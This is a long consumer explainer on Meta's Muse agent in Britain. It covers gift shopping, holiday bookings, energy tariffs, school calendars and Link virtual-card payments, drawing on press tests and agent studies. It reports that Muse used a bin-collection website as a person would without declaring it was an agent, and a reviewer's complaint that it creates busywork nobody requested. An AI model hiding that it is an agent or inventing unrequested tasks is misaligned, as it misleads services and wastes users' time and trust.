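The shopper then approves or refuses the order. GeekRadar warns that a shopper who sees the correct price can easily miss a wrong shoe size. It advises checking the item, the seller and the promised arrival date before approving, when fixing a mistake only means editing the basket. The seller matters because many large shops also list other companies' goods, which may have different delivery times and return terms.

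If the checkout gets stuck, the shopper can open a view of Muse's browser, take over, or stop the task. Taking over keeps the work already done, but testers should record that Muse only partly completed the errand.

After the shopper approves the order and the payment goes through, the retailer sends a confirmation. If Muse can read the shopper's inbox, it can watch for emails about dispatch or delays. A connected shop account may show the same information, but for guest orders Muse depends on the emails.

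Finally, the shopper may need to return the present. MoveTheNeedle.news distinguishes between errors in the order and problems with the request. If the shopper approved a medium jumper and a large one arrives, the order confirmation and the label give clear grounds for a refund. If the uncle hates a novelty apron that exactly matches its listing, the problem was the request, because the order went through correctly.

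Meta says Muse can work through a retailer's returns site with the user's approval, but someone still has to pack and post the parcel. Faisal lists chasing a refund among the jobs Muse can do. Returns and refunds are easier with a connected account because the order is already there.

British shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving it, even if nothing is wrong with it. For a present that arrives on 10 December, that right ends on Christmas Eve, before the recipient has opened it. Many shops extend their return periods over Christmas, so shoppers may want to ask Muse to include the final return date when it proposes a present.

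### Turning saved Reels into an itinerary

Muse needs access to a user's saved Reels to plan a holiday from them. *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026) lists Instagram, the user's inbox and their calendar among the services that the agent needs permission to look through. The calendar is useful because the plan has to fit the dates when the traveller is free.

Muse then has to work out which places the videos show. This is easy if the creator has tagged the location or named the restaurant in the caption, but much harder if the Reel shows an unnamed cove set to music. Muse would have to rely on the pictures, and different coves can look very similar. Meta's example of making a grocery list from a recipe Reel is easier, since recipes usually name their ingredients and a missed one costs little to buy later.

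A sensible agent would say how it identified each place, because a café named in the caption can reasonably be included, while a beach that only looks like one in the Algarve should be checked before planning a day around it.

The next step is to check that each place exists and will be open. A restaurant in an old Reel may have closed, and AI-generated videos can show attractions that were never built. Muse should look for a current official website and check the opening times for the travel dates, since a museum that is open today may close for the winter before the traveller arrives.

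Muse can then put the places in order. Suppose someone has five days and has saved Reels from Porto, Lisbon and the Algarve. The train takes roughly three hours from Porto to Lisbon and another three to Faro, in the Algarve. If they fly in and out of Lisbon, they have to make both journeys there and back, which takes about twelve hours. Flying into Porto and home from Faro cuts that to about six. A list of the most popular places in the Reels wouldn't show this, so the ordering step can be valuable.

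Once Muse has made an itinerary, mistakes are still easy to fix. The traveller can drop Porto, ask for a slower pace or notice that lunch is two hours from the hotel. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* describes an exchange in which the traveller says what they want, the agent suggests options and revises the plan, and then completes the basket if the traveller approves.

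### Booking the flights and rooms

Booking is riskier because prices change and mistakes cost money. For some flights, Muse uses Duffel, a British company that connects other businesses' software to live travel systems. PhocusWire reported in September that Duffel presents the options, makes the booking and handles any changes. Muse can also use its browser to book on an airline's own website. When PhocusWire asked Muse why someone would choose Duffel, it replied that Duffel "is usually the smoother route".

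This is plausible, because a direct connection spares the agent from clicking through pages designed for people. But the easiest way to book isn't always best for the traveller. Someone who books through an intermediary may have to go back to it for a change or refund, so they need to know who sold them the ticket.

Duffel's announcement says users in the US can search, book and manage travel this way, but it doesn't establish what British users can do. The UK partners include easyJet, Jet2 and Trainline, but being able to pull up a booking with a partner doesn't mean Muse can make a new one.

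It is less certain whether Muse can book hotel rooms. When Muse launched in the US, its Duffel connection covered only flights, and Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that accommodation would come later. Duffel has also announced that it is joining forces with Katanox to combine hotel bookings and payments in a single system, which may allow Muse to add rooms.

The UK partner list includes no hotel chain or room-booking website, although easyJet and Jet2 both sell package holidays. Muse would probably have to use its browser to book a hotel separately. Google has gone further with hotels. Travolution reports that Google's AI Mode search lets people book and pay through companies including Expedia, Booking.com and Hilton, though only in the US at the time of the report.

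The order of the bookings matters too. If Muse buys a non-refundable flight and the only affordable hotel then sells out, the traveller is committed to the trip without an affordable place to stay. It is usually safer to book a room with free cancellation first, then the flights, and the restaurant last. Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, so the fare may rise if the traveller approves the room but delays approving the flights.

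A wrong flight is also harder to undo than a wrong jumper, because the 14-day right to cancel online purchases generally doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates. Before approving a booking, travellers should check that the name matches their passport, the airport is the one they expected and the price includes the luggage they need. It makes sense for many people to let Muse build the itinerary but to make the expensive bookings themselves.

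### What happened in the published tests

In the week of the US launch, PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a restaurant table on Resy. *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that the agent completed none of these tasks.

When PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder toilet paper from Amazon, Muse needed the account's login details through a secure link before it could see the order history. Gmail and Calendar each needed their own authorisation, and the checkout still didn't go through. PYMNTS then reordered the toilet paper directly on Amazon in less than 30 seconds. It didn't blame the AI's reasoning, but it compared Muse to an intern who needs detailed instructions and constant supervision.

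That comparison is a little harsh, because connecting an account is mostly a one-off job and the second order should be quicker. But if setup took 20 minutes and each later order saved 30 seconds, the user would need 40 orders to recover the time. An agent saves people much more time on a long search than on a quick reorder.

Two of the three companies, Amazon and Resy, are also unusually hostile to agents, though PYMNTS doesn't say whether their policies caused the failures. The pizza failure is harder to excuse, because pizza is a simple product and the company has no reported ban on agents.

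Muse did get dinner reservations for Eli Tan of The New York Times, who had given it access to OpenTable. It may have failed at much the same errand for PYMNTS because the booking service in that case, unlike OpenTable, doesn't welcome agents.

Muse is strongest at searching for items that meet specific criteria, judging by Radochia's week with it for Android Authority. Radochia collects vintage electronics and told the agent to search eBay twice a day for good deals. The first list had items that were in bad condition or not quite what he wanted. He then asked for things that were new in their box or in excellent condition, sorted by most recent, with a Buy It Now option. After that, he says, it "worked perfectly".

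The search replaced about 30 minutes of looking each evening. Radochia still chose what to buy, and wrote that he wasn't sure how comfortable he was with AI making purchases for him. His test is good evidence that Muse can take over a repeated search after some correction, but it doesn't show whether Muse could have bought one of those old computers.

With everything he had running, Radochia used about 6% of his weekly allowance a day, or about 42% over a week. PYMNTS puts the free version's allowance at 100 million tokens a week, tokens being the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. These are American figures, but they suggest that most people could run a regular search for Christmas presents without having to subscribe.

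Elton Jones tested Muse for Tom's Guide on ten tasks, from reminders to trip alerts, and was amazed at how well it handled them all. That is encouraging for someone who wants help keeping track of a holiday, but reminders and alerts are much easier to complete than bookings, which depend on a shop or airline accepting an order.

Even ten successes out of ten would leave a lot of doubt, because an agent that failed about one errand in four would still have roughly a 5% chance of completing ten in a row. PYMNTS's three failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail three errands in a row one time in eight.

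Bell's review for Wallpaper*, published four days after the UK launch, is more sceptical. After a couple of weeks with Muse, Bell describes a general consensus that the agent can be overly deferential and push its way into conversations. It can also create "busywork around hitherto non-existent tasks". Muse saves no time if it starts planning a New Year party for somebody who never meant to plan one.

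Some of these failures could disappear quickly. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a November Fortune report that Amazon and Meta were negotiating over subjects including advertising and search visibility. PPC Land says Meta is the third large company, after Google and Microsoft, to send shopping agents to online sellers' websites, which gives sellers a reason to make their checkouts work for agents. Meta also has a reason to fix failures, because it earns no fee on an abandoned basket.

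### What research on other agents adds

Larger studies of other agents help explain why a short search may work when a long errand fails. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi, Shi and colleagues gave web agents 300 tasks across 136 live websites, including shopping and travel sites. The best performer, OpenAI's Operator, completed about 61% of the tasks. It completed about 83% of the easy ones, which took a person only a few steps, but 43% of the hardest.

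Long errands give an agent more chances to go wrong. As an illustration, if a trip had eight steps and Muse got each one right 95% of the time, it would complete the whole trip only about 66% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and users can help.

A second study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues, tested how changes to product listings in a mock online shop affected what AI models bought. Moving a product to a different place on the page could change how often a model bought it. An agent can therefore complete a purchase without errors and still have picked the product partly because of where it appeared.

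Neither study tested Muse. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so Operator's 61% is a poor estimate of how often Muse succeeds today. British websites, connected accounts and Meta's partnerships could also raise or lower the rate. The pattern in the results is more useful than the scores, because it shows that a fair test of Muse has to include long errands and check the quality of the purchase as well as whether the order went through.

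### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be completion rates on British websites. A tester could give Muse several hundred errands with clear conditions, such as finding a child's waterproof coat in a particular size for under £40, delivered by 20 December. The errands should be split among partners with a connected account, partners that Muse only browses, and shops with no partnership. Comparing the three groups would show how much the partner list matters.

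The test would need to be fairly large. If Muse completed 45 of 50 errands, its measured success rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Testers should also repeat the same errands on different days, because stock, prices and web pages change.

Travel itineraries and bookings need separate scores, because a good plan for Portugal might otherwise score highly even if the traveller had no way of getting there. Testers could use Reels whose locations they already know, then count how many places Muse identifies correctly and how many will be open on the travel dates. They could then check whether it books the agreed transport and rooms at the agreed price.

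Testers should also record how many minutes the user spent explaining, correcting and taking over. They should count errands the agent gave up on separately from those it got wrong. If the agent says it couldn't buy a coat for Christmas, the parent still has time to buy one elsewhere, but if it orders the wrong size, the parent may not find out until Christmas morning.

Meta is in the best position to supply these figures because Muse already keeps a record of its actions. Complaints made through the CMA's online form can reveal common problems, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of errands people attempted. Meta could publish that number and the share of orders that arrived as approved, broken down by retailer and by whether the user had connected an account.

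## What energy deals and school calendars demand

Muse could get an energy deal or a school calendar wrong and still appear to have finished the errand. A shopper finds out about a wrong order when the parcel arrives, but a household on the wrong energy tariff gets an ordinary-looking bill, and a parent may first hear about a missed school date from another parent.

Nobody has published a test of Muse comparing British energy tariffs or building a calendar from a British school's emails. The best guides to how well it would do are the demands of each job and a few tests of similar work, mostly in the United States.

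### What Meta promises on energy

*Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access* (Cole, 2026) lists "searching for a cheaper energy deal" among the tasks Meta says Muse can help with, which matches the launch post. Neither mentions changing supplier. Faisal's heading about jobs "handed to an agent" includes "bills", which could lead people to expect more. A household saves no money until it acts on a recommendation, so people should know whether they are handing over only the search or the switch as well.

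Comparing energy deals takes some calculation because a tariff has no single price. Suppliers charge a unit rate for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) used and a daily standing charge, which applies even on days when the household uses no energy. The yearly cost is the unit rate multiplied by the kWh used in the year, plus the standing charge multiplied by 365. Gas and electricity have separate rates, so a household that wants one deal for both has to calculate the cost of each.

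Rates also vary between the 14 regions of Great Britain, so Muse needs the postcode. It needs the household's payment method and meter type too, since some tariffs are only for people with a smart meter, a prepayment meter or an electric car. Northern Ireland has a separate energy market and regulator, so a Muse user in Belfast needs a different search.

The price cap is a useful benchmark but easy to misread. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, limits the unit rates and standing charges on default tariffs, which people end up on if they don't choose a deal. The headline figure is what a household with typical usage would pay in a year, so a household that uses more pays more. For January to March 2026, it was £1,758 for a home paying for gas and electricity by direct debit, with electricity averaging about 27.7p per kWh plus a standing charge of about 55p a day.

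Ofgem resets the cap every three months and publishes the current rates for each region on its website. By the time Muse launched in Britain, Ofgem had reset the cap three times since that £1,758 figure, but plenty of web pages still show old caps. An agent that used one could compare this winter's deals with last winter's prices. It should give the dates covered by the cap it uses, especially in December, because the next reset is on 1 January.

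### How a guess about usage changes the answer

In this invented example, electricity Tariff A costs 25p per kWh plus 60p a day, and Tariff B costs 27p per kWh plus 40p a day.

| Electricity used in a year | Tariff A | Tariff B | Cheaper tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 kWh | £894 | £875 | B, by £19 |
| 3,650 kWh | £1,131.50 | £1,131.50 | Neither |
| 4,000 kWh | £1,219 | £1,226 | A, by £7 |

Tariff A's standing charge is £73 a year higher, but each kWh costs 2p less. A household has to use 3,650 kWh a year to break even.

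An agent that guesses usage can therefore recommend the wrong tariff even if it does every sum correctly. Suppose the only bill in a household's inbox covers three winter months, when it used 1,000 kWh. If Muse multiplies that by four, it gets 4,000 kWh and recommends Tariff A. But the household uses less in summer, and its true annual total is 2,700 kWh, so on Tariff A it pays £19 a year too much.

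The monthly direct debit is no better a guide, because it may include repayment of an old debt or build up credit for the winter. Muse should look for the yearly usage on a statement or in the supplier's online account. Many suppliers email only a notice that a bill is ready and a login link, so access to the inbox may not be enough.

Getting the meter type wrong can cost a household much more than £19. With an Economy 7 meter, electricity is cheaper for seven hours at night and usually more expensive during the day. Suppose an Economy 7 tariff costs 15p per kWh at night and 33p during the day, while an ordinary tariff costs 26p at all times and has the same standing charge. A household using 2,700 kWh a year would save about £5 on Economy 7 if it used 40% of its electricity at night. If it used only 20% at night, it would pay about £92 more than on the ordinary tariff. Muse therefore can't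 work out which tariff is cheaper from yearly usage alone.

Exit fees can also turn a saving into a loss. Suppose the household that uses 2,700 kWh is already on Tariff A, with six months left and a £50 fee for leaving early. If its usage is spread evenly, Tariff B would save it about £9.50 over those six months, so switching now would leave it about £40 worse off. Some suppliers charge a separate exit fee for each fuel, which would increase the loss.

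Suppliers can't charge an exit fee in the last 49 days of a fixed deal, so the best advice may be to wait, which an agent should be good at. Muse could note the date when the 49 days begin, run the comparison again that week and send the household the result. Tariff B might be gone by then, but another deal may have replaced it.

Before acting on a recommendation, a household can ask Muse for the yearly usage it assumed and the source of that figure, both rates for each tariff, any exit fee, and the date the new price ends. The household needs these details to check a claim such as "you could save £120". Checking takes a few minutes with a bill to hand.

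### Switching supplier

The household chooses a tariff and agrees a contract with the new supplier, which arranges the switch and contacts the old one. Switching normally takes no more than five working days, and the gas and electricity stay on throughout. The household may need to send a meter reading around the day of the switch. The old supplier then has six weeks to issue a final bill. The old supplier can sometimes block the switch if the household has owed it money for more than 28 days.

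Customers have 14 days to cancel the new contract, so a wrong tariff is easier to undo than a wrong flight. But they have to notice the mistake in time, and the first bill may not arrive until after the 14 days. By then, they may have to pay another exit fee to leave, and their old tariff may have closed to new customers.

To go beyond searching, Muse would have to fill in the supplier's application in its browser. The form asks for a name, an address and usually bank details, because many fixed deals require a direct debit. A card stored in a wallet, which is enough to buy a jumper, may be no use here. Muse should also ask for approval before submitting the form, since doing so would share personal details and commit the household to a contract. None of Meta's UK partners is an energy supplier.

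For most people, it makes sense to let Muse find and explain the deal, then fill in the application themselves. The application takes perhaps ten minutes, and they see the contract terms on the supplier's own page.

### Muse can't phone a British supplier

Some energy problems, such as a disputed meter reading or a wrongly charged exit fee, need a phone call. Eli Tan's call to a dental insurer suggested that Muse could handle these calls too, but Meta hasn't brought the feature to Britain.

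Muse can call US businesses for paid subscribers in the US, according to Keverenge (2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Meta began limited testing in September and opened the feature to all its American subscribers in November. The feature is not available in Canada, although Muse already was (Qureshi, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*). British users who need to speak to a supplier still have to ring it themselves.

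The American service would be useful if it came to Britain. The agent can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold, according to Karissa Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Engadget, 2026). Stanciuc's *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (2026) adds that it can get quotes from businesses and give the user a transcript of the call. A transcript could help a customer whose supplier later denied having waived a fee.

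However, a person might make the call instead of the AI. Stanciuc, summarising a Reuters investigation of internal posts, describes a September trial in which Meta let human contractors place some of the calls that its employees requested. Meta switched the option on for half its staff, who could opt out. Some employees warned that sensitive information could reach call-centre workers by accident. Meta's spokesperson said that feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would release the option only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures".

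A supplier's security check may require an account number, a date of birth and an address. Someone might be happy for software to read these out but object to a contractor hearing them, so Meta would need to tell users whether a person or software would make the call before they agreed to it. Facebook's earlier assistant M, which it tested in Messenger from 2015, relied on human "trainers", and Stanciuc reports that M never got beyond about 30% automation before the company closed it in 2018.

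### Muse and accredited comparison sites

Households can already do this errand for free on price comparison sites. Ofgem accredits such sites under its voluntary Confidence Code, which has rules on independence from suppliers and the accuracy of prices shown. The sites store tariffs in a database, collect meter and usage details in a fixed order, and can often start the switch. An agent that reads suppliers' web pages one by one has more chances to miss a deal or mix up two regions' rates.

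Accredited comparison sites have a conflict of interest because they earn commission, and they may not be able to switch customers to every tariff they list. They also can't read a customer's old contract to find the exit fee, and customers who don't know their yearly usage may have to accept an estimate.

Muse could therefore be more useful for searching these sites than for replacing them. It could collect the usage, meter type and exit fee from the household's paperwork, enter them on two accredited sites and explain any difference between the results. It could also repeat this every few months, which hardly anyone does by hand. Companies such as Look After My Bills already offered to switch customers between deals automatically before the energy crisis of 2021, when the cheap deals disappeared.

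One small experiment suggests how Muse might behave on a comparison site. Tom Loosemore, who runs WhenIsBins, a tool for looking up British bin collection dates, asked a friend in the US to have Muse find the dates for the friend's brother in the UK. Muse could have used the tool's website or either of two connections meant for software, one of them designed for AI agents. *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that Muse used the website, moved through it as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent.

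Muse used the bin lookup site without special help, which is mildly encouraging because an energy comparison also starts with an address and a form. But a comparison site that doesn't detect an agent filling in its form can't prompt it for the source of its numbers. If Muse has guessed the household's energy usage, even a well-designed site will return an exact price based on that guess.

### From the school inbox to the family calendar

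According to GeekRadar, Meta's demonstration of the school errand uses a sample inbox to show how Muse can look for school-related messages. Finding them is the first step and probably the easiest, particularly in an inbox that Meta has prepared. A real inbox may hold years of newsletters, messages from two schools and a football club, and emails that contain only an alert about a new notice in the school's app. To read that notice, Muse would have to open the app's website and log in.

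Muse then has to extract the dates. A newsletter might say that Year 2's nativity is "next Thursday", and Muse needs the newsletter's date and each child's year group to interpret that. British schools also write 4 December as 04/12, which an American would read as 12 April. Nobody has reported Muse making this mistake, but it launched first in the US, and a parent can easily check for it.

Schools change their plans as well. Suppose one email puts the nativity on Thursday 10 December and a later one moves it to the Friday. Muse should replace the first entry with the second. If it keeps both, the parent will notice the conflict and ask the school. If it misses the second email, the calendar will still show Thursday afternoon, and the parent will have no reason to doubt it.

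Muse next has to look for clashes. It can detect that the nativity overlaps with a dental appointment only if the appointment is in a calendar it can access. Many parents keep their work meetings in their employer's account, which they may not be allowed to connect. Two children at different schools can have different half-terms or training days, so Muse needs to label each date with the right child. When two events clash, the family still has to decide who goes to which.

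Muse then adds the entries and sets the reminders. A reminder on the day of an event often comes too late, because parents need time to return a consent form, pay for a trip or find a shepherd's costume. An agent that reads the whole email could set a reminder for each deadline as well as for the event, which would save parents more trouble than a plain list of dates.

Missing entries are harder to find than wrong ones. Suppose a term has 20 dates and Muse enters 18 correctly but misses two. A parent who checks each entry against the emails linked to it will find all 18 correct and may conclude that the calendar is complete. To find the missing two, they need a separate list, such as the term dates on the school's website.

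Before relying on Muse, a parent can test it fairly safely by asking it to build a calendar for last term, whose events they already know, and counting the dates it missed. This gives a better idea of how well it will handle that school's emails than a demonstration would, and a missed date does no harm because the event is over.

### What Muse can read, send and learn from school emails

For the basic errand, Muse needs permission to read email and access to the calendar to enter the dates. A parent who also wants Muse to reply to the school, for example to confirm a place on a trip, has to let it send email.

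An agent that can't send email might still contact someone through the calendar, because adding another person to an event often sends them an invitation. It is simpler to let Muse write to a private calendar and have a parent check the entries before sharing them.

Permission to read an inbox can reveal a lot even if nothing leaves it. A series of school emails gives a child's name, school and year group, and often where the child will be at a particular time. Some mention allergies, medicines, special educational needs, behaviour or free school meals. UK data protection law gives extra protection to health information. Muse is only for adults, so the children in these emails can't have their own accounts or see the settings that control what it reads.

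The emails also contain other families' personal information. A class list may include parents' phone numbers, a party invitation gives a home address, and a parent who replies to everyone may mention their own child's illness. Data protection law generally exempts what individuals do for purely household purposes, so a parent organising a family calendar faces little legal risk. As a company, Meta can't rely on that exemption for its own use of the data.

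A parent can limit what Muse sees by giving the school a separate email address and connecting only that inbox, which keeps bank statements and medical letters out of reach. Muse would still see details about other children in the school's messages, but the arrangement fits the ICO and CMA's advice to start with limited access. The separate inbox should also be easier for Muse to search.

Muse may also need permission to read the inbox for longer than people expect. According to GeekRadar, a standing request in one of Muse's spaces can continue after the chat where it began. This suits a school calendar because new dates keep arriving, but Muse then has to keep reading the inbox. The end of each term is a sensible time to check Muse's activity log.

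### How Muse coped with family admin

In the closest published test, an American parent gave Muse real household jobs in September. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) summarises the results secondhand. Muse sorted a cluttered inbox into a daily digest of important emails. It also went through credit card statements and found an unused subscription worth cancelling, the nearest any published test came to a bill-saving errand.

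Muse did badly at the children's admin. It couldn't complete a school sign-up form because a Google login blocked it. It couldn't read the discussion about organising a Girl Scouts group because it was on WhatsApp, and it failed to renew a Girl Scouts membership when the payment page timed out. It also couldn't organise a birthday party at a trampoline park, because the job relied heavily on human judgement.

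The WhatsApp failure is likely to matter in Britain, where many parents use the app for class groups. British users can chat to Muse inside WhatsApp, but it can't necessarily read their other conversations. If the school emails the date of the cake sale and a parent changes it in the group chat, Muse may have only the old date. Cole, writing the day after the UK launch, also reports that Muse can't yet access many apps.

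Muse did better at reading than at getting through other organisations' forms. When a writer tried to book a medical check-up through it, The News International reports, Muse collected a date of birth and part of a Social Security number, then got stuck verifying the insurance. The writer had handed over sensitive details and still had no appointment. An energy switch could stall in much the same way after the household had supplied its bank details.

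While working on a recurring cookie order, Muse also noticed that it was mistakenly adding same-day delivery fees that the writer didn't want. Catching such mistakes is useful when comparing energy tariffs, because an overlooked charge can change which one is cheapest, but this one case is weak evidence that Muse would notice an exit fee.

These results come from one household and an early version of the product, and some of the failures may no longer occur. The results suggest that Muse can handle the school errand, which is mostly reading, when the dates arrive by email. They don't show how many dates it would miss, because a digest of important emails can be useful without being complete.

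Parents already find AI helpful for planning. In *Can AI Apps Help Carry the Mental Load for Moms?*, a blog post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, a mother at a child's birthday party credits ChatGPT with planning a ten-day road trip with several national parks and child-friendly hikes. A parent planning a holiday can give the AI most of the information it needs and reject anything unsuitable, but a school calendar depends on facts that the parent may not have read yet.

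A proper test of the school errand would use several families' real inboxes, with a person listing every date before Muse starts. The testers could then count missed dates and wrong dates separately, and check whether Muse picked up later changes. For energy, they could use households whose yearly usage, meter type and exit fees are known, and compare Muse's recommendation with the cheapest suitable tariff available that day. They should leave the usage out of some requests to see whether Muse asks for it or guesses.

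## What Link does when Muse pays

Link protects the buyer's card much better than it protects the purchase. It hides the real card number from Muse and limits what a shop can charge, but it can't check whether Muse has chosen the right item. British buyers don't get the free purchase protections that Meta advertised in the US, so when an order goes wrong they depend mostly on the shop and UK law.

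British users will see the name Onelink instead of Link. Link changed its UK brand on 30 May 2026 and says the wallet is the same.

### From the basket to the bank statement

Before Muse can pay through Link, the user has to connect it to a Link account. They start in Muse, sign in to Link or open an account, and enter their identity and payment details. They also set up a passkey, which replaces a password with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill, a product manager at Link, describes the connection as standard OAuth, which many websites use to give another service limited access without sharing a password.

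Connecting the account doesn't authorise any spending. When Muse reaches a checkout, it sends Link a spend request for up to a stated amount at a particular shop. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, requires the agent to write at least 100 characters about what it is buying and why. The agent can also list the items, postage and tax separately.

The user then approves or refuses the request. According to Stripe's September announcement, Muse users approve the total in the chat. Link requires a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID for every approval and doesn't accept a password, so that only a person can approve a request.

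One answer on Link's help page gives users 30 minutes to respond to an approval request, and another gives them 10. This may be because, according to Stripe's developer guide, the customer has 30 minutes but the agent's software stops checking for a reply after 10 unless the developer changes the setting. Under either limit, a request Muse sends at 2am during an overnight search will expire while the shopper is asleep. Link won't charge anything, but Muse will have to send a new request once the shopper is awake.

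After approval, Link places a hold on the user's card for the requested amount and gives Muse a payment credential (a card number or code for that purchase). Muse enters it at the checkout, and the shop charges the final price. The shop has up to seven days to collect the money before the hold lapses, which could be a problem if it charges only on dispatch and takes ten days to send the item.

The payment then appears in the Link app and on the bank statement, sometimes with "LINK*" before the shop's name. Link doesn't have access to the order details, so the shopper has to find the size and delivery address in the shop's confirmation or Muse's log. If no confirmation arrives, Muse may have given the shop a different email address from the one in the Link account.

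### Direct checkout and virtual cards

When a shop accepts Link, Muse can pay directly. According to Stripe's guide, an agent at a supported checkout looks for a hidden field designed for AI software and enters a code called a Link Pay Token, which lasts for up to 30 minutes. The code fills in the whole payment step, including the billing and delivery addresses, so the agent has less to mistype. Link also identifies the shop itself.

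At other shops, Muse types a virtual card number into the ordinary payment form. Stripe says this card works once and only for the approved purchase. In the example in Stripe's developer guide, the card expires 12 hours after the agent makes the request.

On this route the agent supplies the shop's name and web address. If Muse mistakes a fake website for a well-known shop, the approval screen could show the well-known shop's name. The user needs to check the web address as well as the name.

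Meta's promise that Muse can't see payment methods applies to the user's real card, but software still has to enter the virtual number. Stripe advises developers to save that number in a private file, because it could otherwise end up in the AI model's transcript or a log. A leaked number would be of limited use to a thief, because it can't pay for more than the approved amount and stops working after the purchase.

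Neither route guarantees an order. Stripe's list of obstacles that agents can report includes login pages, anti-bot software and captchas, which are puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Link says approving a request doesn't prove that the shop received payment, so the user should look for an order confirmation.

### Which kind of card British users get

Descriptions of the card differ between the US and the UK. In the US, Meta said that Link generates a one-time-use card. UK launch coverage describes a unique digital version of the user's card that only agents using Link can access. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* reports Meta's description as a "one-off digital version of your card for agents". This does little to resolve the difference, because "one-off" can mean either single-use or unique.

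A one-time card has a new number for each purchase. A unique digital version might last for many purchases, like the substitute number that Apple Pay stores on a phone. Hill wrote that Link would soon support "agentic tokens", which may be what the British description refers to. If so, a stolen number could still work after the first purchase, and the buyer's safety would depend on Link refusing any charge without a fresh approval.

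Stripe and Meta haven't published enough to show which version applies in Britain. Stripe's technical documentation describes one-time credentials but doesn't include British customers. On 23 November, the day before the UK launch, Link's help page listed the agent wallet as available to people who had opened accounts in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Two days after the launch, Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* listed agent payments as available only to US and Canadian customers.

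Those lists differ, and both conflict with Meta's statement that Muse uses Onelink in the UK. The most likely explanation is that Stripe hasn't updated its documentation. It's also possible that the UK has a separate arrangement, which would explain the different wording.

Users can compare the last four digits of the card on two order confirmations from shops where Muse filled in an ordinary card form. Different digits would suggest a new card each time. Stripe hasn't clarified whether the number stops working after one purchase, so British buyers can't be sure that it does.

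The options someone sees also depend on the country where they opened their Link account. Changing the address later doesn't change the account's country, so a person who moved from Boston to Leeds may see different options from a neighbour who opened theirs in the UK.

### Shop Pay and PayPal

Shop Pay is the other way to pay with Muse in Britain. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reports that Muse users can use it at stores that run on Shopify. This is convenient for buying from small independent shops, many of which use Shopify, but it doesn't work elsewhere. A virtual card should work at most shops that take cards online.

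PayPal would be a third payment option once Muse offers it in Britain. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported in September that Meta and PayPal had agreed to let Muse users pay PayPal merchants worldwide.

PayPal's usual Buyer Protection can refund people when an item doesn't arrive or differs significantly from its description. That would be an advantage over Link for British users, if PayPal applies it to purchases by Muse. It wouldn't cover an order that matched the listing but wasn't what the user had asked Muse to buy.

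### A £50 pair of shoes in the wrong size

Suppose a parent asks Muse to buy school shoes in size 2, but Muse puts size 3 in the basket. The total is £50 including delivery. The parent recognises the shop, sees a reasonable price and approves. Link issues a single-use virtual card, Muse pays with it, and the shoes arrive in the wrong size.

The payment went through as Stripe designed it, and the shop charged the amount the parent had approved. The approval screen may not show the size, because the list of items is optional. If Muse misreads the basket as containing size 2, its description could say size 2, and Link has no order details to check that against.

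The virtual card is much better at stopping theft. If someone later steals the shop's payment records, the card number in them will no longer work. If the shop had hidden a £50 monthly subscription in the order, it couldn't charge the same card for the second payment.

Muse could still cause a second charge by accident. If the checkout freezes after the shop has taken the money, an agent may try again. Stripe tells developers to reuse the same reference number for each retry so Link recognises the attempts as one purchase. But if Muse starts a new purchase, the parent will get a second request, and approving it could buy another pair. Link advises people to check their Link activity and the shop's order history first.

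The table assumes that Link issued a single-use card.

| What goes wrong | Does Link prevent it? | Where the parent should go first |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card number from the shop | Yes, after the purchase | Usually nowhere, because the number no longer works |
| The shop tries to take a second £50 | Yes | Link or the bank, if a charge still gets through |
| Muse orders size 3 by mistake | No | The shop, to cancel and return them |
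| Muse orders size 2 but the shop sends size 3 | No | The shop, which must put it right |
| The shoes fall apart after two weeks | No | The shop |
| The shoes arrive late | No | The shop |
| The shop is fake and sends nothing | No, but it can't charge the card again | The bank and Link |

### When the total changes after approval

Some checkouts add postage or tax only after the buyer enters card details. If the £50 shoes turn out to cost £54.99, Muse needs a new approval for the full £54.99. Stripe can sometimes raise the limit on the existing card, but only before Muse has used it. Otherwise, Muse has to cancel the request and start again. If the final price is lower, the shop charges the lower amount.

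Groceries are harder because supermarkets often work out the final bill when they pack the order. The total can change when they weigh loose vegetables or replace something that is out of stock. If a shopper approves £82, a final bill of £79.50 should cause no difficulty, but a card with an £82 limit shouldn't pay a bill of £84. Stripe's guide instructs the agent to make a new request when a charge goes over the limit. It doesn't cover what happens if the supermarket finds the extra £2 at 6am, when the customer is asleep and the delivery is about to leave.

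A spend request sets a maximum, so Muse could ask for £90 to cover an £82 shop. That would make a failed delivery less likely, but it would also let the supermarket charge up to £8 more without asking. The shopper can make a sensible choice only if Muse shows both the current total and the maximum.

The seven-day limit could also be a problem at Christmas, when people book delivery slots weeks ahead. A single-use card may expire before the supermarket charges it. A card saved in the customer's supermarket account may work better, but if Muse pays with it, the payment doesn't go through Link and Link's spending limit doesn't apply.

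A payment limit also won't block an unsuitable substitute if the price is within the limit. A supermarket could replace a nut-free cake with one containing almonds at the same price. Families with allergies should set their substitution preferences with the supermarket, or turn substitutions off, before letting Muse reorder.

### Link's purchase protections don't cover UK residents

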